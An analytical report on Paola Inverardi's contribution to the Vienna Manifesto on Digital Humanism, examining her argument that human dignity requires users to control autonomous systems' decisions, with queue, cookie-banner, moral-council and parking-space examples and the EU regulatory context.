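# Paola Inverardi and the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism

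## The Vienna Manifesto and Inverardi's part in the movement

Digital humanism is the programme of describing, analysing and influencing how technology and people shape each other, with human rights as the standard. It became an organised movement in May 2019, when 32 authors, most of them academics, issued the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. The Manifesto launched the Digital Humanism Initiative at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology, which runs the movement's lectures and workshops. Erich Prem of the University of Vienna, a leading member of the movement, points out in *Principles of digital humanism* (Prem, 2024) that Milad Doueihi had already used the term *humanisme numérique* in 2011.

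Paola Inverardi is an Italian computer scientist who works on software engineering. She was at the University of L'Aquila when she wrote for the movement and is now at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in the same city. She studies autonomous systems, which she defines as software or machines that make decisions independently or on a user's behalf. These include programs that sort loan applications as well as driverless cars. She argues that people need their own software to uphold their moral choices when they deal with these systems.

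### From workshop to manifesto

TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics held the first international workshop on digital humanism on 4 and 5 April 2019. More than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society came, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Summary* (2019) of the event. Lawyers, sociologists, philosophers and economists spoke alongside computer scientists, and they agreed that computer science alone could not adequately address the problems it had helped create. In the closing session, participants discussed a proposal for a manifesto. They finished the text together online over the following weeks.

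All sixteen people whom the Digital Humanism Initiative lists under *Speakers* became authors of the text, and sixteen others joined them. Hannes Werthner of TU Wien heads the list. (Prem counts 31 authors, probably because the published list runs two names, James Larus and Marco Aiello, together on one line.)

The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) consists of six paragraphs of diagnosis and eleven principles. It opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web: "The system is failing." According to the manifesto, a few companies monopolise the Web, social media stir up extremist opinion, users end up in filter bubbles where they meet only views like their own, people lose their privacy, and digital surveillance spreads.

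The Manifesto traces these troubles to human choices. People build values, economic interests and assumptions about the world into software, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not, and the code then hides these choices. The rest of the Manifesto depends on this claim, because people can change what they chose. It calls on digital humanists to study how technology and people affect each other and, above all, to change how that interaction develops. Its method draws on the critical reasoning across disciplines practised by the Vienna Circle, the philosophers and scientists who met in the city between the world wars.

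### The eleven principles

Five of the principles are political and legal:

- Designers should make digital technologies promote democracy and inclusion.
- A democracy cannot do without privacy and free speech, so the movement should put both at the centre of its work.
- Lawmakers must establish effective regulations, rules and laws on the basis of a broad public debate. These should ensure accurate prediction, fairness and equality, accountability, and transparency in programs and algorithms.
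- Regulators need to intervene against technology monopolies and restore competition, because governments should not leave all decisions to markets.
- Humans must go on making any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights, and those who decide must be responsible and accountable. "Automated decision making systems should only support human decision making, not replace it."

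Inverardi also works on two of these. The Vienna Manifesto treats privacy as something a democracy needs and does not derive it from the respect that each person can claim. The word "dignity", which is in the title of Inverardi's chapter, does not appear in the manifesto. But the manifesto does call for full respect for universal human rights, and most accounts of human rights rest on dignity, so the two differ more in emphasis than in doctrine.

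It is unclear which decisions the manifesto's rule on human decisions covers. The rule's opening is limited to decisions that could affect human rights, but its sentence about automated systems has no such limit. Read on its own, that sentence would stop a spam filter from deleting a message without being asked. The rule is surely meant to cover only decisions that could affect human rights, but a great many decisions could do so, and the Vienna Manifesto gives no test for identifying them.

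The remaining six of the eleven principles concern the people who make and teach technology. Computer scientists must work with the social sciences and humanities. Universities have a special responsibility as places of new knowledge and critical thought, and researchers in universities and industry must engage openly with the wider society. Practitioners should accept shared responsibility for what they build and understand that no technology is neutral. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism also calls for curricula that combine the humanities, the social sciences and engineering, and for schools to teach informatics and its effects on society as early as possible.

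By the latest count on the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Supporters* page, 1,269 people have signed.

### What Inverardi contributed

Inverardi is a contributor to the movement but not one of its founders. She is not among the Manifesto's 32 authors or the speakers of April 2019. She may have signed it since, but the Digital Humanism Initiative shows only the total number of signatories and the ten newest names, and hers is not one of them.

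Her documented part begins with *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, a collection edited by Werthner, Prem, Edward A. Lee and Carlo Ghezzi and published by Springer in 2022. The book reprints the Manifesto and has 46 chapters in eleven parts, on subjects including platform monopolies, music streaming and the Covid-19 pandemic. Inverardi's "The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems" is the fourth chapter in the table of contents, which the Digital Humanism Initiative published as *Contributions*. It closes the opening part, "AI, Humans, and Control", after chapters by Lee, by Nadia Magnenat Thalmann on social robots, and by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Russell is best known for asking how humanity can keep control of machines more capable than itself, while Inverardi asks how one person can keep control when a machine decides about her or for her.

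On 3 March 2022 she spoke at the movement's fourth workshop in Vienna. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Program* (2022) lists her talk as "making humans digital to remain human: the exosoul project"; EXOSOUL is the L'Aquila research project from which the chapter comes. TU Wien's report *Science is political!* (2022) includes her among the researchers who presented results and ideas there. The talks and discussions contributed to the thirteen-page *Research, Innovation, and Education Roadmap for Digital Humanism* (Prem, Hardman and colleagues, 2022), which appeared the next month and set out guidelines for research and development, innovation, and education. Inverardi's talk was therefore part of the material used for the roadmap, but this does not establish that any recommendation in it is hers.

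There is less record of Inverardi's involvement after that. The movement's 637-page textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), has 39 chapters, none of them by her. Other contributors cover subjects close to hers. Viola Schiaffonati writes about "moralizing technologies", and Ghezzi and three colleagues write about responsible software engineering.

Her name is also missing from the Initiative's signed public statements. *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025) includes the 409 entries on the list for a 2025 open letter on European regulation (a few are duplicates and one is a test), and Inverardi is not among them. *A public statement on the EU AI Act*, by Ghezzi, Köszegi and colleagues, has six names, none of them hers. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement on the chatbot's risks for democracy, carries only the Initiative's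 name. It would be rash to infer disagreement from her absence, since people fail to sign letters for many reasons.

In *The Future of Computer Science in Academia* (2026), the Digital Humanism Initiative announced an online panel for 6 October with Inverardi, Gaétan Hains of the Université Paris-Est Créteil and Alexander Wolf of the University of California, Santa Cruz, moderated by Werthner. The panel's three questions were what computer scientists should teach, how and on what they should do research, and what place their subject should have in the university. The announcement doesn't include any speaker's answers, so it is evidence of a continuing connection but not of Inverardi's views.

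Prem, a prominent figure in the movement, cites the chapter (as "Paola (2022)", mistaking her first name for her surname) among proposals for a new human right to human decision-making. This is slightly surprising, because the chapter proposes more software as the remedy.

### Objections to the programme

The Vienna movement has inherited long-standing criticisms of humanism, which Prem, a participant in the movement, collects. Critics say that humanists took the educated white European man as their model of the human being and helped to impose his values on everyone else. They also say that humanists thought too much about individuals and too little about society, and disregarded animals and the environment. Lucci and Osti add that a thinker who never states what a human being is still sets a standard and marks off those who deviate from it, without having to defend either.

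Prem answers that the movement has absorbed the criticism. He classes it as a "critical post-humanism", meaning a humanism revised in response to its critics. (The label can confuse readers, because the better-known post-humanists expect artificial intelligence to supersede people, which digital humanists reject outright.) As evidence, he notes that digital humanists criticize computer science for fixating on the single user, discuss colonialism and the misrepresentation of women online, and increasingly call for sustainable technology. Werthner, Stanger and colleagues likewise describe the field's subject as the relationships between people, society, nature and machines.

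This describes the movement since 2019 better than it defends the founding text. The Manifesto mentions ecology once, in its diagnosis, and none of its eleven principles is about the environment. Everyone who wrote it worked in Europe or the United States. The 2022 collection, by contrast, has a chapter on decolonising technology from the perspective of the Global South, and the Digital Humanism Initiative scheduled a summer school in Accra, Ghana, for August 2026.

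Prem also makes two criticisms that are harder to answer. He finds the movement's response to the problems it describes "not yet fully convincing", above all because it lacks proposals for technological alternatives, and he notes that developers cannot use it directly as a guideline for building systems. Inverardi's EXOSOUL is an obvious counter-example to the first criticism, since it proposes a technology and she presented it to the movement two years before Prem's article appeared. One project does not answer a criticism of a whole field, and EXOSOUL may not work, but the criticism is a good reason to examine this chapter among the 46.

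Prem's other criticism is of what he calls an inherent paradox. Computing models practically everything, including living beings, in numbers and rules, and so in effect treats humans and machines as equivalent. Digital humanists work with that model yet reserve a special place for people, and Prem thinks they still have trouble saying where the boundary lies. Perhaps the boundary need not depend on what machines can do. The Vienna Manifesto already granted in 2019 that machines surpass humans at many tasks in speed, precision "and even analytic deduction". Its rule on human decisions rests instead on accountability, because somebody has to answer for the outcome. Dorothea Winter, who co-wrote the textbook's opening chapter, makes this argument in Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control*, where she calls for an accountable human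 for every consequential decision that an AI system takes. The argument holds however capable machines become. Winter's demand is weaker than the Manifesto's, though, because her wording allows the system to take the decision as long as a person answers for it.

In *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?* (Pezzano, 2024), Giacomo Pezzano, a philosopher at the University of Turin, objects that the Vienna approach is "extroverted" because its followers look outward at technology and ask how to humanise it. He recommends an "introverted" digital humanism, whose followers would ask how technology changes people and might "re-humanize" them.

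Pezzano argues that human reason depends on the media in which people think, and so is not a fixed faculty that they bring to their tools. Cheap books gave Renaissance and Enlightenment humanists their habits of abstraction, doubt and first-hand criticism, which they mistook for reason itself. In his view, digital media will form a different kind of reason, so a movement that sets out to preserve human rationality is trying to preserve something that is already changing. He sees the influence of books even in the choice of a manifesto, which consists only of written words. He would like a playable one, and thinks that Machiavelli today would do best to make *The Prince* as a video game. He does not claim that people and machines are indistinguishable, or that games should replace books.

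His criticism does fit some of the Manifesto's wording. The Manifesto calls for people to shape technology "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans", which, taken literally, nobody has ever managed. But three paragraphs earlier it describes a "co-evolution of technology and humankind", and the first of Prem's five principles summarizing the movement is that digital technologies change people. Prem adds, using a comparison from Lee, that partial control is still control, since humans farm and breed animals without directing the evolution of nature.

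So the movement can accept Pezzano's premise, but he offers no way to tell a good change from a bad one. A medium that wrecks attention and a medium that trains judgement both alter the mind, and anyone who calls the second "re-humanizing" is applying a standard. Digital humanists at least state theirs. In a passage that Carrigan quotes in *What is digital humanism?*, Julian Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter write that digital change can help people exercise more freedom, reason and responsibility. They welcome the change and judge it by these older standards. The standards came out of books too, as Pezzano could reply, but their origin doesn't settle whether they are good.

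His objection is relevant to Inverardi's work. Software that upholds a person's moral choices needs some record of them, and if technology helped form those choices, the software may end up protecting the influence of other software.

### The movement in 2026

The movement is flourishing as an institution. TU Wien has had a UNESCO Chair on Digital Humanism since 2023, held by Peter Knees, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's five-year review, *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2024). The first research conference took place in Vienna in November 2025. The Initiative reports that readers had downloaded the textbook a million times by March 2026, and that its fellowship for researchers drew a record 497 applications for the summer of 2027.

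The movement's politics have narrowed to defending European Union law. In July 2025 Prem presented a petition to the European Parliament's Petitions Committee, asking the EU to fully enforce its rules for online platforms and dominant technology companies and to press ahead with the AI Act. All the political parties supported the petition, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*. The Initiative calls the Commission's answer "diplomatic but positive" and has sent back a list of remaining concerns.

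In March 2026 four members of the movement, Ghezzi, Lee, Lynda Hardman and Julia Neidhardt, organised a workshop on how AI is changing computer science and what universities should do about it. It was held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Schloss Dagstuhl's *The Role of Computer Science in the New World* (2026) lists 23 participants. Inverardi is not among them, though the October panel discussed much the same questions. The organisers planned to produce a research and education roadmap and another manifesto.

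## Human dignity as control over one's data and decisions

The first half of Inverardi's *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a chapter of only five pages, is an argument for giving people control over the systems that decide for them. She writes it as continuous prose, but it has five steps:

1. Autonomous systems increasingly make decisions independently or on people's behalf.
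2. In doing so they take over choices that the law leaves to each person, such as whether to be generous.
3. Protecting personal data does not protect those choices.
4. Lawmakers act only after a problem has appeared, and ethical guidelines leave the power with the producers.
5. So human dignity requires that people themselves control information about them and the decisions that systems make on their behalf.

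Few people would dispute that machines make more decisions than they used to. The problem with the argument is that the word "dignity" appears in its conclusion but in none of the earlier steps.

### Where the concept comes from

Inverardi takes the concept of human dignity from the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), issued by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The Group's fifteen members, who advise the European Commission, proposed nine principles and put human dignity first. They define it as "the recognition of the inherent human state of being worthy of respect". From this they conclude that there are limits to how algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge. They also want legal limits on passing machines off as human beings, and want people to keep the right to reserve some tasks for humans.

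Inverardi adopts the phrase about respect almost word for word, then adds that a person must be able to control information about herself and the decisions that systems make for her. The Group places control over decisions under its principle of autonomy, which requires systems to honour people's ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions". It places control over information under its principle of data protection and privacy. Inverardi merges both principles into dignity. She also calls dignity the most important of the Group's values, whereas the Group lists it first without ranking it.

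The Group itself calls autonomy an important aspect of human dignity, so treating control as part of dignity has some basis. But it makes the argument too easy, because anyone who shows that a system limits a person's control has then also shown that it violates her dignity, which is a much more serious charge.

Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that people who appeal to dignity often mean something more concrete, such as autonomy or equal treatment, and would do better to name it. The word appears six times in the EU's AI Act without a definition. Inverardi does better because she states what she means by it. Still, replacing "dignity" with "control" throughout her argument would make it somewhat less forceful without changing the reasoning.

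### Kant's dignity and human authorship

The best-known philosophical account of dignity is Immanuel Kant's. As Rueda and colleagues summarise it, human beings have dignity because they are rational and can give themselves moral rules, so nobody may treat them merely as means. The European Group on Ethics echoes Kant when it describes autonomy as people's capacity to legislate for themselves. The group considers "autonomous" a misnomer for machines and puts the word in quotation marks, but Inverardi leaves the marks out.

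Kant's idea of dignity strongly protects a narrow class of choices, because he holds that a person who gives herself a moral rule must be able to will that everyone follow it. Inverardi writes of "preferences" and "dispositions", which need not pass any such test, so her idea covers many more choices, including some that nobody would defend as a matter of principle.

In the Kantian tradition nobody can lose her dignity, so it is puzzling how a machine could threaten it. Rueda and colleagues suggest a charitable reading, in which people who complain of a violation mean that somebody treated a person as if she had no dignity. Inverardi's definition fits this reading because it concerns whether others recognise a person as worthy of respect.

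In their chapter of *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Klaus Staudacher base digital humanism on a different idea, human authorship, which they tie to the practice of holding one another responsible. *Digitaler Humanismus*, a project page of bidt, the Bavarian research institute where Nida-Rümelin works on the subject, explains that people who hold each other responsible thereby treat each other as rational and, at least in principle, free. In an essay on digital humanism and generative AI for bidt, Nida-Rümelin adds that human beings can be moved by reasons in what they judge, do and feel.

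An author, then, acts for reasons and answers for the result. Authorship is more demanding than control. Someone who clicks "accept" to get rid of a pop-up exercises a sort of control, but she is hardly an author. In bidt's interview *Digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin also says that authorship needs social support, including education and a welfare state, and that people should be able to shape their own lives "if they do not hinder others". Inverardi sets a looser limit and would leave a choice to the individual as long as it breaks no law and no fundamental right.

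### Five people in a queue

Inverardi's main example of why that difference matters is a program that manages a queue by serving people in order of arrival. A user who wants to give up her place to an older woman cannot do so, because the program applies the developer's idea of fairness instead of hers.

The example does show that data protection is not enough. If the program stored no names and shared nothing, nobody's privacy would suffer, but the user still couldn't give up her place. (In Inverardi's telling, the program may also have passed the user's personal details to the service provider, but that is a separate wrong.) The same thought experiment is awkward for Inverardi's definition of dignity, because it shows that a person can have full control over her data and none over the decision.

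The following example is this report's own, since Inverardi's chapter gives no numbers. Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva are queuing in that order, and each needs ten minutes at the counter. Ben wants to help Dan and could do so in two ways. The table shows how many minutes each person waits.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Ben and Dan swap places | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
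| Ben lets Dan in ahead of him | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Dan gains twenty minutes either way. If he and Ben swap, Ben loses twenty minutes and nobody else's position changes. If Ben lets Dan in, Ben and Carla each lose ten minutes, though nobody asked Carla. In a longer queue, everyone standing between the two men would also lose a place.

Now suppose the office closes after serving three people. If Ben swaps, he goes home without being served. If he lets Dan in, Ben gets served and Carla goes home, so Ben gets credit for a kindness at her expense.

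Letting Dan in breaks no law and violates no fundamental right, so the choice belongs to Ben under Inverardi's test. It does not belong to him under Nida-Rümelin's, because letting Dan in hinders Carla. Nida-Rümelin's test is better. A choice is purely personal only if everyone it burdens has agreed to bear the burden, and fewer choices pass than one might expect. Even the swap can fail, because if Dan needs twenty-five minutes at the counter, Carla keeps her third place but waits fifteen minutes longer.

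Inverardi mentions people who "exchange their positions", which is a swap, and a user who wants to "leave her position to an older lady", which could mean either swapping places or letting the lady in ahead of her. She doesn't separate the two cases, but a program easily could. It might allow swaps freely and let someone in only after asking everybody in between. She is right that this poses no technical difficulty.

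### An inconvenience or an indignity?

On its own, the rigid queue looks like an inconvenience. The program applies one known rule to everybody. It doesn't classify Ben or deceive him, which are the wrongs the European Group on Ethics lists under dignity. He has lost a little autonomy and may be annoyed.

Inverardi expects this reply and answers that digital systems have made many kinds of processes more rigid than the law requires, and that people keep hearing the excuse "yes this could be possible, but the system does not allow it". She offers no data on how often this happens, but most readers will have experienced it.

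The excuse is a better example than the queue. A clerk who gives it has listened to a person's reason and accepted it, but still can't act on it. It then makes no difference whether her reasons are good, which seems like a failure to treat her as a rational being. It also conflicts with the European Group's demand for meaningful human intervention in matters that concern human beings. Officials applied rigid rules long before computers, but they could choose not to enforce them. If the real offence is that clerks can't act on good reasons, the obvious remedy is to give them the authority to make exceptions, and users may need no new powers of their own.

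Rigid rules also have a use, which Inverardi does not consider because her example involves a generous user and an older woman. Suppose that Dan is Ben's manager. If the program allows swaps, Dan can expect Ben to swap with him, and Ben must either agree or refuse his boss directly. A ban on swaps would give Ben an excuse to refuse. People can also sell places that they are free to give away, and a clerk who is allowed to make exceptions for good reasons can make them for friends.

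How much it matters depends on what people are queuing for. At a bakery, letting customers be kind is worth a few unwanted favours. Most applicants on a waiting list for public housing would rather have a rule that nobody can bend, and they could reasonably say that such a rule respects their dignity. Rueda and colleagues note a similar pattern in the debate over care robots for the elderly, where both supporters and opponents have appealed to dignity.

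### Cookie banners and the limits of regulation

Inverardi's second example is cookies, the small files with which websites recognise and track their visitors. EU law requires sites to ask permission before they use most cookies. (Inverardi credits the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, but the requirement comes from the older ePrivacy Directive.) Inverardi says sites ask in such a complicated and time-consuming way that even experts often end up simply choosing between accepting and refusing.

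There is evidence that consent given through cookie banners does not reflect what users want. GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform* reports a finding by the privacy organisation noyb that only 3 to 10 per cent of users actively want tracking, while up to 90 per cent consent to it. If 90 per cent of a site's visitors consented and no more than 10 per cent actively wanted tracking, at least 80 per cent would be agreeing to something they did not actively want. Some of them may not mind being tracked, and noyb campaigns against these banners, but the gap is too large for these points to explain away.

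The cookie example is stronger than the queue example because refusing a cookie pushes nobody else back, so the choice is much closer to being purely personal. It also shows how a producer can make a legal right meaningless through the design of the screen where people exercise it. But it doesn't show that regulation must fail, because noyb blames misleading design, and lawmakers could ban that or stop sites from designing the question themselves.

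The European Commission proposed to do the latter in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the plan, under which users would consent with one click and save their preferences centrally in the browser. The member states dropped the automated signal from their draft in June 2026. They announced an agreed position that puts no duty on browsers on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

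The governments would reduce the number of banners mainly by requiring fewer questions. White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that sites would not need consent for cookies that provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure. Rudl (2026) remarks drily in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments want fewer banners, but not too few. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the governments' text would also let companies develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027.

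Inverardi's 2022 complaint about cookies therefore still holds at the end of 2026. Her more general claim, that legislation follows problems rather than preventing them, has also held up. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October, gives the dates. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and most of its rules have applied since August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards bodies missed two deadlines. A ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes without consent, which Philip Haynes discusses in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, took effect on 2 December 2026, long after people had begun making such deepfakes.

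Delay doesn't prove that the rules are too weak. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that the latest changes have only bought time, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponed rules still include human oversight. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August, eight years after the European Group on Ethics asked for something very similar in 2018 under the heading of human dignity.

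The GDPR also protects people's choices more than Inverardi acknowledges. It gives them a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, though a place in a queue would rarely qualify. Turki (2026) writes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights as workers. Trade union researchers warn, however, that the planned changes would weaken employees' data rights.

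Inverardi cites the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines and the European Commission's 2020 white paper, and objects that such schemes leave "the power and the burden" of protecting users with the producers. This is true of any voluntary code, however good. Legal analysis also has limits. The foreword to *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), a report by the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group for the EU's data protection supervisor, concedes that data protection authorities face ethical questions "that legal analysis alone cannot address".

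Inverardi concludes that users need control of their own. But a producer who designs a banner to wear people down has the same motive to ignore choices they express in other ways. She writes that the queue program "only requires that the system is properly designed" to respect a user's choice, but the producer designs that system. In practice, lawmakers would have to make producers respect users' choices, and lawmakers' slowness was one reason for seeking another solution.

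## Which decisions belong to the user: hard and soft ethics

People cannot control every decision a system makes for them, and few would want passengers to be able to make their cars run red lights. Inverardi therefore needs to separate the decisions a system may make alone from those its user may override. She takes the distinction from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at the Oxford Internet Institute.

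### Floridi's distinction

Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, compares regulation to the rules of a game, from which players can learn which moves are legal but not which are good. For that they need ethics, which he divides into hard and soft. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning people use to make or challenge laws. His examples are the struggle against apartheid and the Icelandic law that requires employers to prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics, which he also calls "post-compliance ethics", deals with the same questions of right and wrong, but it concerns what somebody ought to do "over and above the existing regulation", without trying to break, change or get round it.

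An action falls within soft ethics only if it is feasible, legal and compatible with human rights. Floridi draws this space as a trapezoid with feasibility as its base, law and human rights as its sides, and no top, because there is no limit to the good that somebody might do.

He adds that soft ethics depends on good law, because doing a little more than a bad law requires is no great achievement. He therefore thinks it is out of place in countries where governments disregard human rights, such as China, North Korea and Russia, and in those where people first need to change the regulations, such as the United States. That leaves mainly the European Union, where he hopes soft ethics will help companies, governments and other organisations become good corporate citizens.

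### From organisations to users

Inverardi keeps Floridi's definitions almost word for word. But whereas Floridi addresses organisations that already comply with the law and wonder what else they should do, Inverardi puts each user's moral and privacy preferences under soft ethics. In slides for a talk in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) associates soft ethics with individuals and hard ethics with systems.

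This gives individuals a more direct role. In Floridi's scheme, people's moral views shape the law, the law constrains companies, and companies constrain what their customers can do. Inverardi would also let customers intervene when the machine is about to decide.

The change has drawbacks. Hard ethics shrinks to the rules a producer must comply with, such as the GDPR, and no longer includes campaigning against an unjust law. Soft ethics changes even more, because it now covers what users prefer, which is not the same as what they ought to do. A passenger who tells her car never to give way to anybody breaks no law, so Inverardi's scheme protects her preference, even though she does nothing "over and above" what the law requires. Inverardi uses the edges of Floridi's trapezoid to mark the limits within which users decide for themselves.

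She also omits his condition about bad laws, which matters because software that always puts the law first would enforce an unjust law more reliably than an official would.

Other engineers have since adopted the distinction. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts safety and certification under hard ethics, and autonomy, privacy and fairness under soft ethics, where trade-offs are possible. Sorting whole values this way cannot work, because European law already protects privacy. Inverardi handles privacy better by placing the GDPR under hard ethics and people's differing privacy preferences under soft ethics. The law then sets a minimum, and users choose any protection beyond it.

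### The decision rule

Inverardi's account yields a rule with four parts:

1. The law binds. The producer must ensure that the system complies with it, and no user can override it.
2. Within the law, the preference that a user expresses counts.
3. If she expresses none, the system follows the default ethics that its producer built in. In the queue program, this is order of arrival.
4. Where the preferences of several parties meet, they need a moral agreement.

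Agreement will constantly be necessary, because Inverardi counts groups and even society as a whole as possible "users". She also expects agreements between a user and the system, whose default reflects the producer's moral choices.

### How the Jiminy Cricket architecture reaches agreement

Inverardi cites *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) on moral agreements. Its design, named after the insect that acts as Pinocchio's conscience, gives a machine a "moral council" in which each stakeholder is represented by a software avatar.

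In their example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. If they all find some action ethical, the house takes it. If they don't, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It builds arguments from each stakeholder's norms and from what its sensors detect, and it labels each norm with the values behind it. The legal system's argument for calling the police rests on health and legality. The parents want to handle the matter themselves, for the sake of health, responsibility and autonomy. The manufacturer does not want to report customers unless the law requires it, which serves their interests and their privacy. The child objects that medical use would not count as illegal, but an observation that the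 use is recreational defeats this.
2. It looks for the largest sets of arguments that contain no conflict and can answer every attack from outside. Here there are two. One has the legal system's argument, the other has the parents' and the manufacturer's, and both include the observation.
3. It compares the values behind the two sets, using a ranking that it received in advance. This ranking has legality at the top and health at the bottom. On what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other, it has one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything, so the house calls the police.

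The system can then explain the decision by listing which arguments it accepted and what defeated the others.

The result depends heavily on the ranking. If autonomy came first, the same procedure would keep the police out. Even with legality first, the two sets tie under an alternative "elitist" principle, because both include health, the lowest-ranked value. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the ranking, and they leave the question of how to choose one to future research. They suggest that certification authorities might supply it, and that users might set their own where little is at stake. They also worry that a user who wrote her norms after seeing everyone else's would have an unfair advantage.

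*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a more developed version. The system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, and if that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in that context. It never takes a majority vote. Ties can still occur, and stakeholders must foresee the sensitive situations.

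The design does not fit Inverardi's rule as it stands. Liao and colleagues refuse to always put the law above the other stakeholders, whereas Inverardi treats the law as binding. An engineer could fix this by removing illegal actions before the council considers the rest. A bigger difference is that the council settles disagreements inside one machine, while Inverardi's main example involves two machines, each with its own passenger.

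### Two cars and one parking space

Two connected autonomous cars, A and B, approach the last free parking space at a shopping mall. Each carries one passenger, and B's passenger is in poor health. Both cars are rented, so they follow their producers' default, which Inverardi calls utilitarian. Each car looks for the free space nearest to its destination, and if two cars select the same space, the closer one gets it, which in this case is A.

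B's passenger is willing to trade some privacy for help, so her car sends A information about her health. A's passenger is disposed to be generous to people in poor health, so car A leaves the space to B.

The law does not settle who gets the space, so under the decision rule the passengers' preferences count. If A's passenger had expressed no preferences, she would have got the space by default. The agreement consists of one disclosure and one concession, and does not require a moral council. Inverardi compares the disclosure to the "baby on board" signs that drivers already display.

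### Questions that Inverardi raises herself

Inverardi asks what happens when a car has several owners or is for rent, how a passenger would disclose her condition to the cars around her, and how she would set the car's soft ethics to match her own.

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that she co-wrote, answers much of this. Passengers carry their ethical profiles on their phones. In the paper's airport scenario, Alice and Bob each scan an assistive robot, pass it their profile and select the conditions that apply to them, such as "elderly" or "injured". The preferences therefore belong to the passenger and leave with her, and the robots destroy her information afterwards.

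The robots then negotiate over a lift that holds one wheelchair. Each user has graded how willing she is to give way to people in various conditions. When Alice's robot receives a claim from Bob's, it adds up the grades Alice gives to Bob's disclosed conditions, subtracts the grades for her own conditions, and accepts if the result is above zero. Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly. Alice grades this at 2 and her own conditions total 4, so her robot refuses and makes its own claim. Bob's robot then adds that he may miss his flight, which Alice grades at 5. The result is now 7 − 4 = 3, so Alice's robot gives way.

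This leaves open what a rented car should do when its two passengers disagree, or when the rental company has its own preferences. A moral council inside the car might help, if people could agree on the ranking. The cars would also need a common protocol. In the airport scenario, one imaginary company makes both robots, but rival carmakers would have to agree on a protocol or be required to use one.

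### Does the example need soft ethics?

Inverardi does not discuss the objections that follow. The most serious is that her "utilitarian" default is not very utilitarian. Utilitarians want the best total consequences for everyone, and a car's distance from a space is a poor measure of that. If the walk would hurt B's passenger much more than A's, a utilitarian default that considered illness would give B the space, regardless of how A's passenger felt. The table shows which car parks under each arrangement.

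| | Closest car parks | Default that weighs illness | Inverardi's rule, with closest car as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's passenger is generous | A | B | B |
| A's passenger is not generous | A | B | A |

In Inverardi's example, the top row, a better default would have produced the same result as her rule. The two differ only when A's passenger is not generous, and then the sick passenger does worse under her rule. So the example is good evidence against the closest-car default, but it does not show that the user's preference should decide.

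The best reply is that a default takes the space from A's passenger, whereas Inverardi's rule lets her give it. She may have reasons that no producer knows about, such as a bad knee that she would rather not mention to strangers. People also disagree about how much they owe to strangers, and a carmaker has no particular authority to settle the matter. (In her Pisa slides Inverardi cites both sides of a related debate, over whether every car should have the same mandatory ethics setting or each passenger an "ethical knob".)

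This is persuasive when the stake is a few minutes' walk. It is much less persuasive in the version by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues (2023), which Inverardi also co-wrote, where both cars are at a hospital and both passengers have an emergency. Most people would want medical need to decide that case, and lawmakers could make that a legal rule that users cannot override. For everyday cases, it is sensible to combine the two approaches by setting a default that weighs illness and letting passengers override it. Inverardi's rule allows this because it does not specify the default.

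### Lies, privacy and awkward pairs

Nothing in the example stops a healthy passenger from claiming to be ill, and the users in *RobEthiChor* also declare their own conditions. Inverardi could reply that most drivers tolerate the same risk with "disabled on board" signs, but a driver has to buy a sign, whereas a passenger could set her software once to claim illness in every car park. If enough people did so, generous passengers would turn off generosity in their own software. A better reply is that a doctor or public authority could issue a digital certificate confirming a person's need for priority without naming the illness, although this would not help someone who felt faint that morning.

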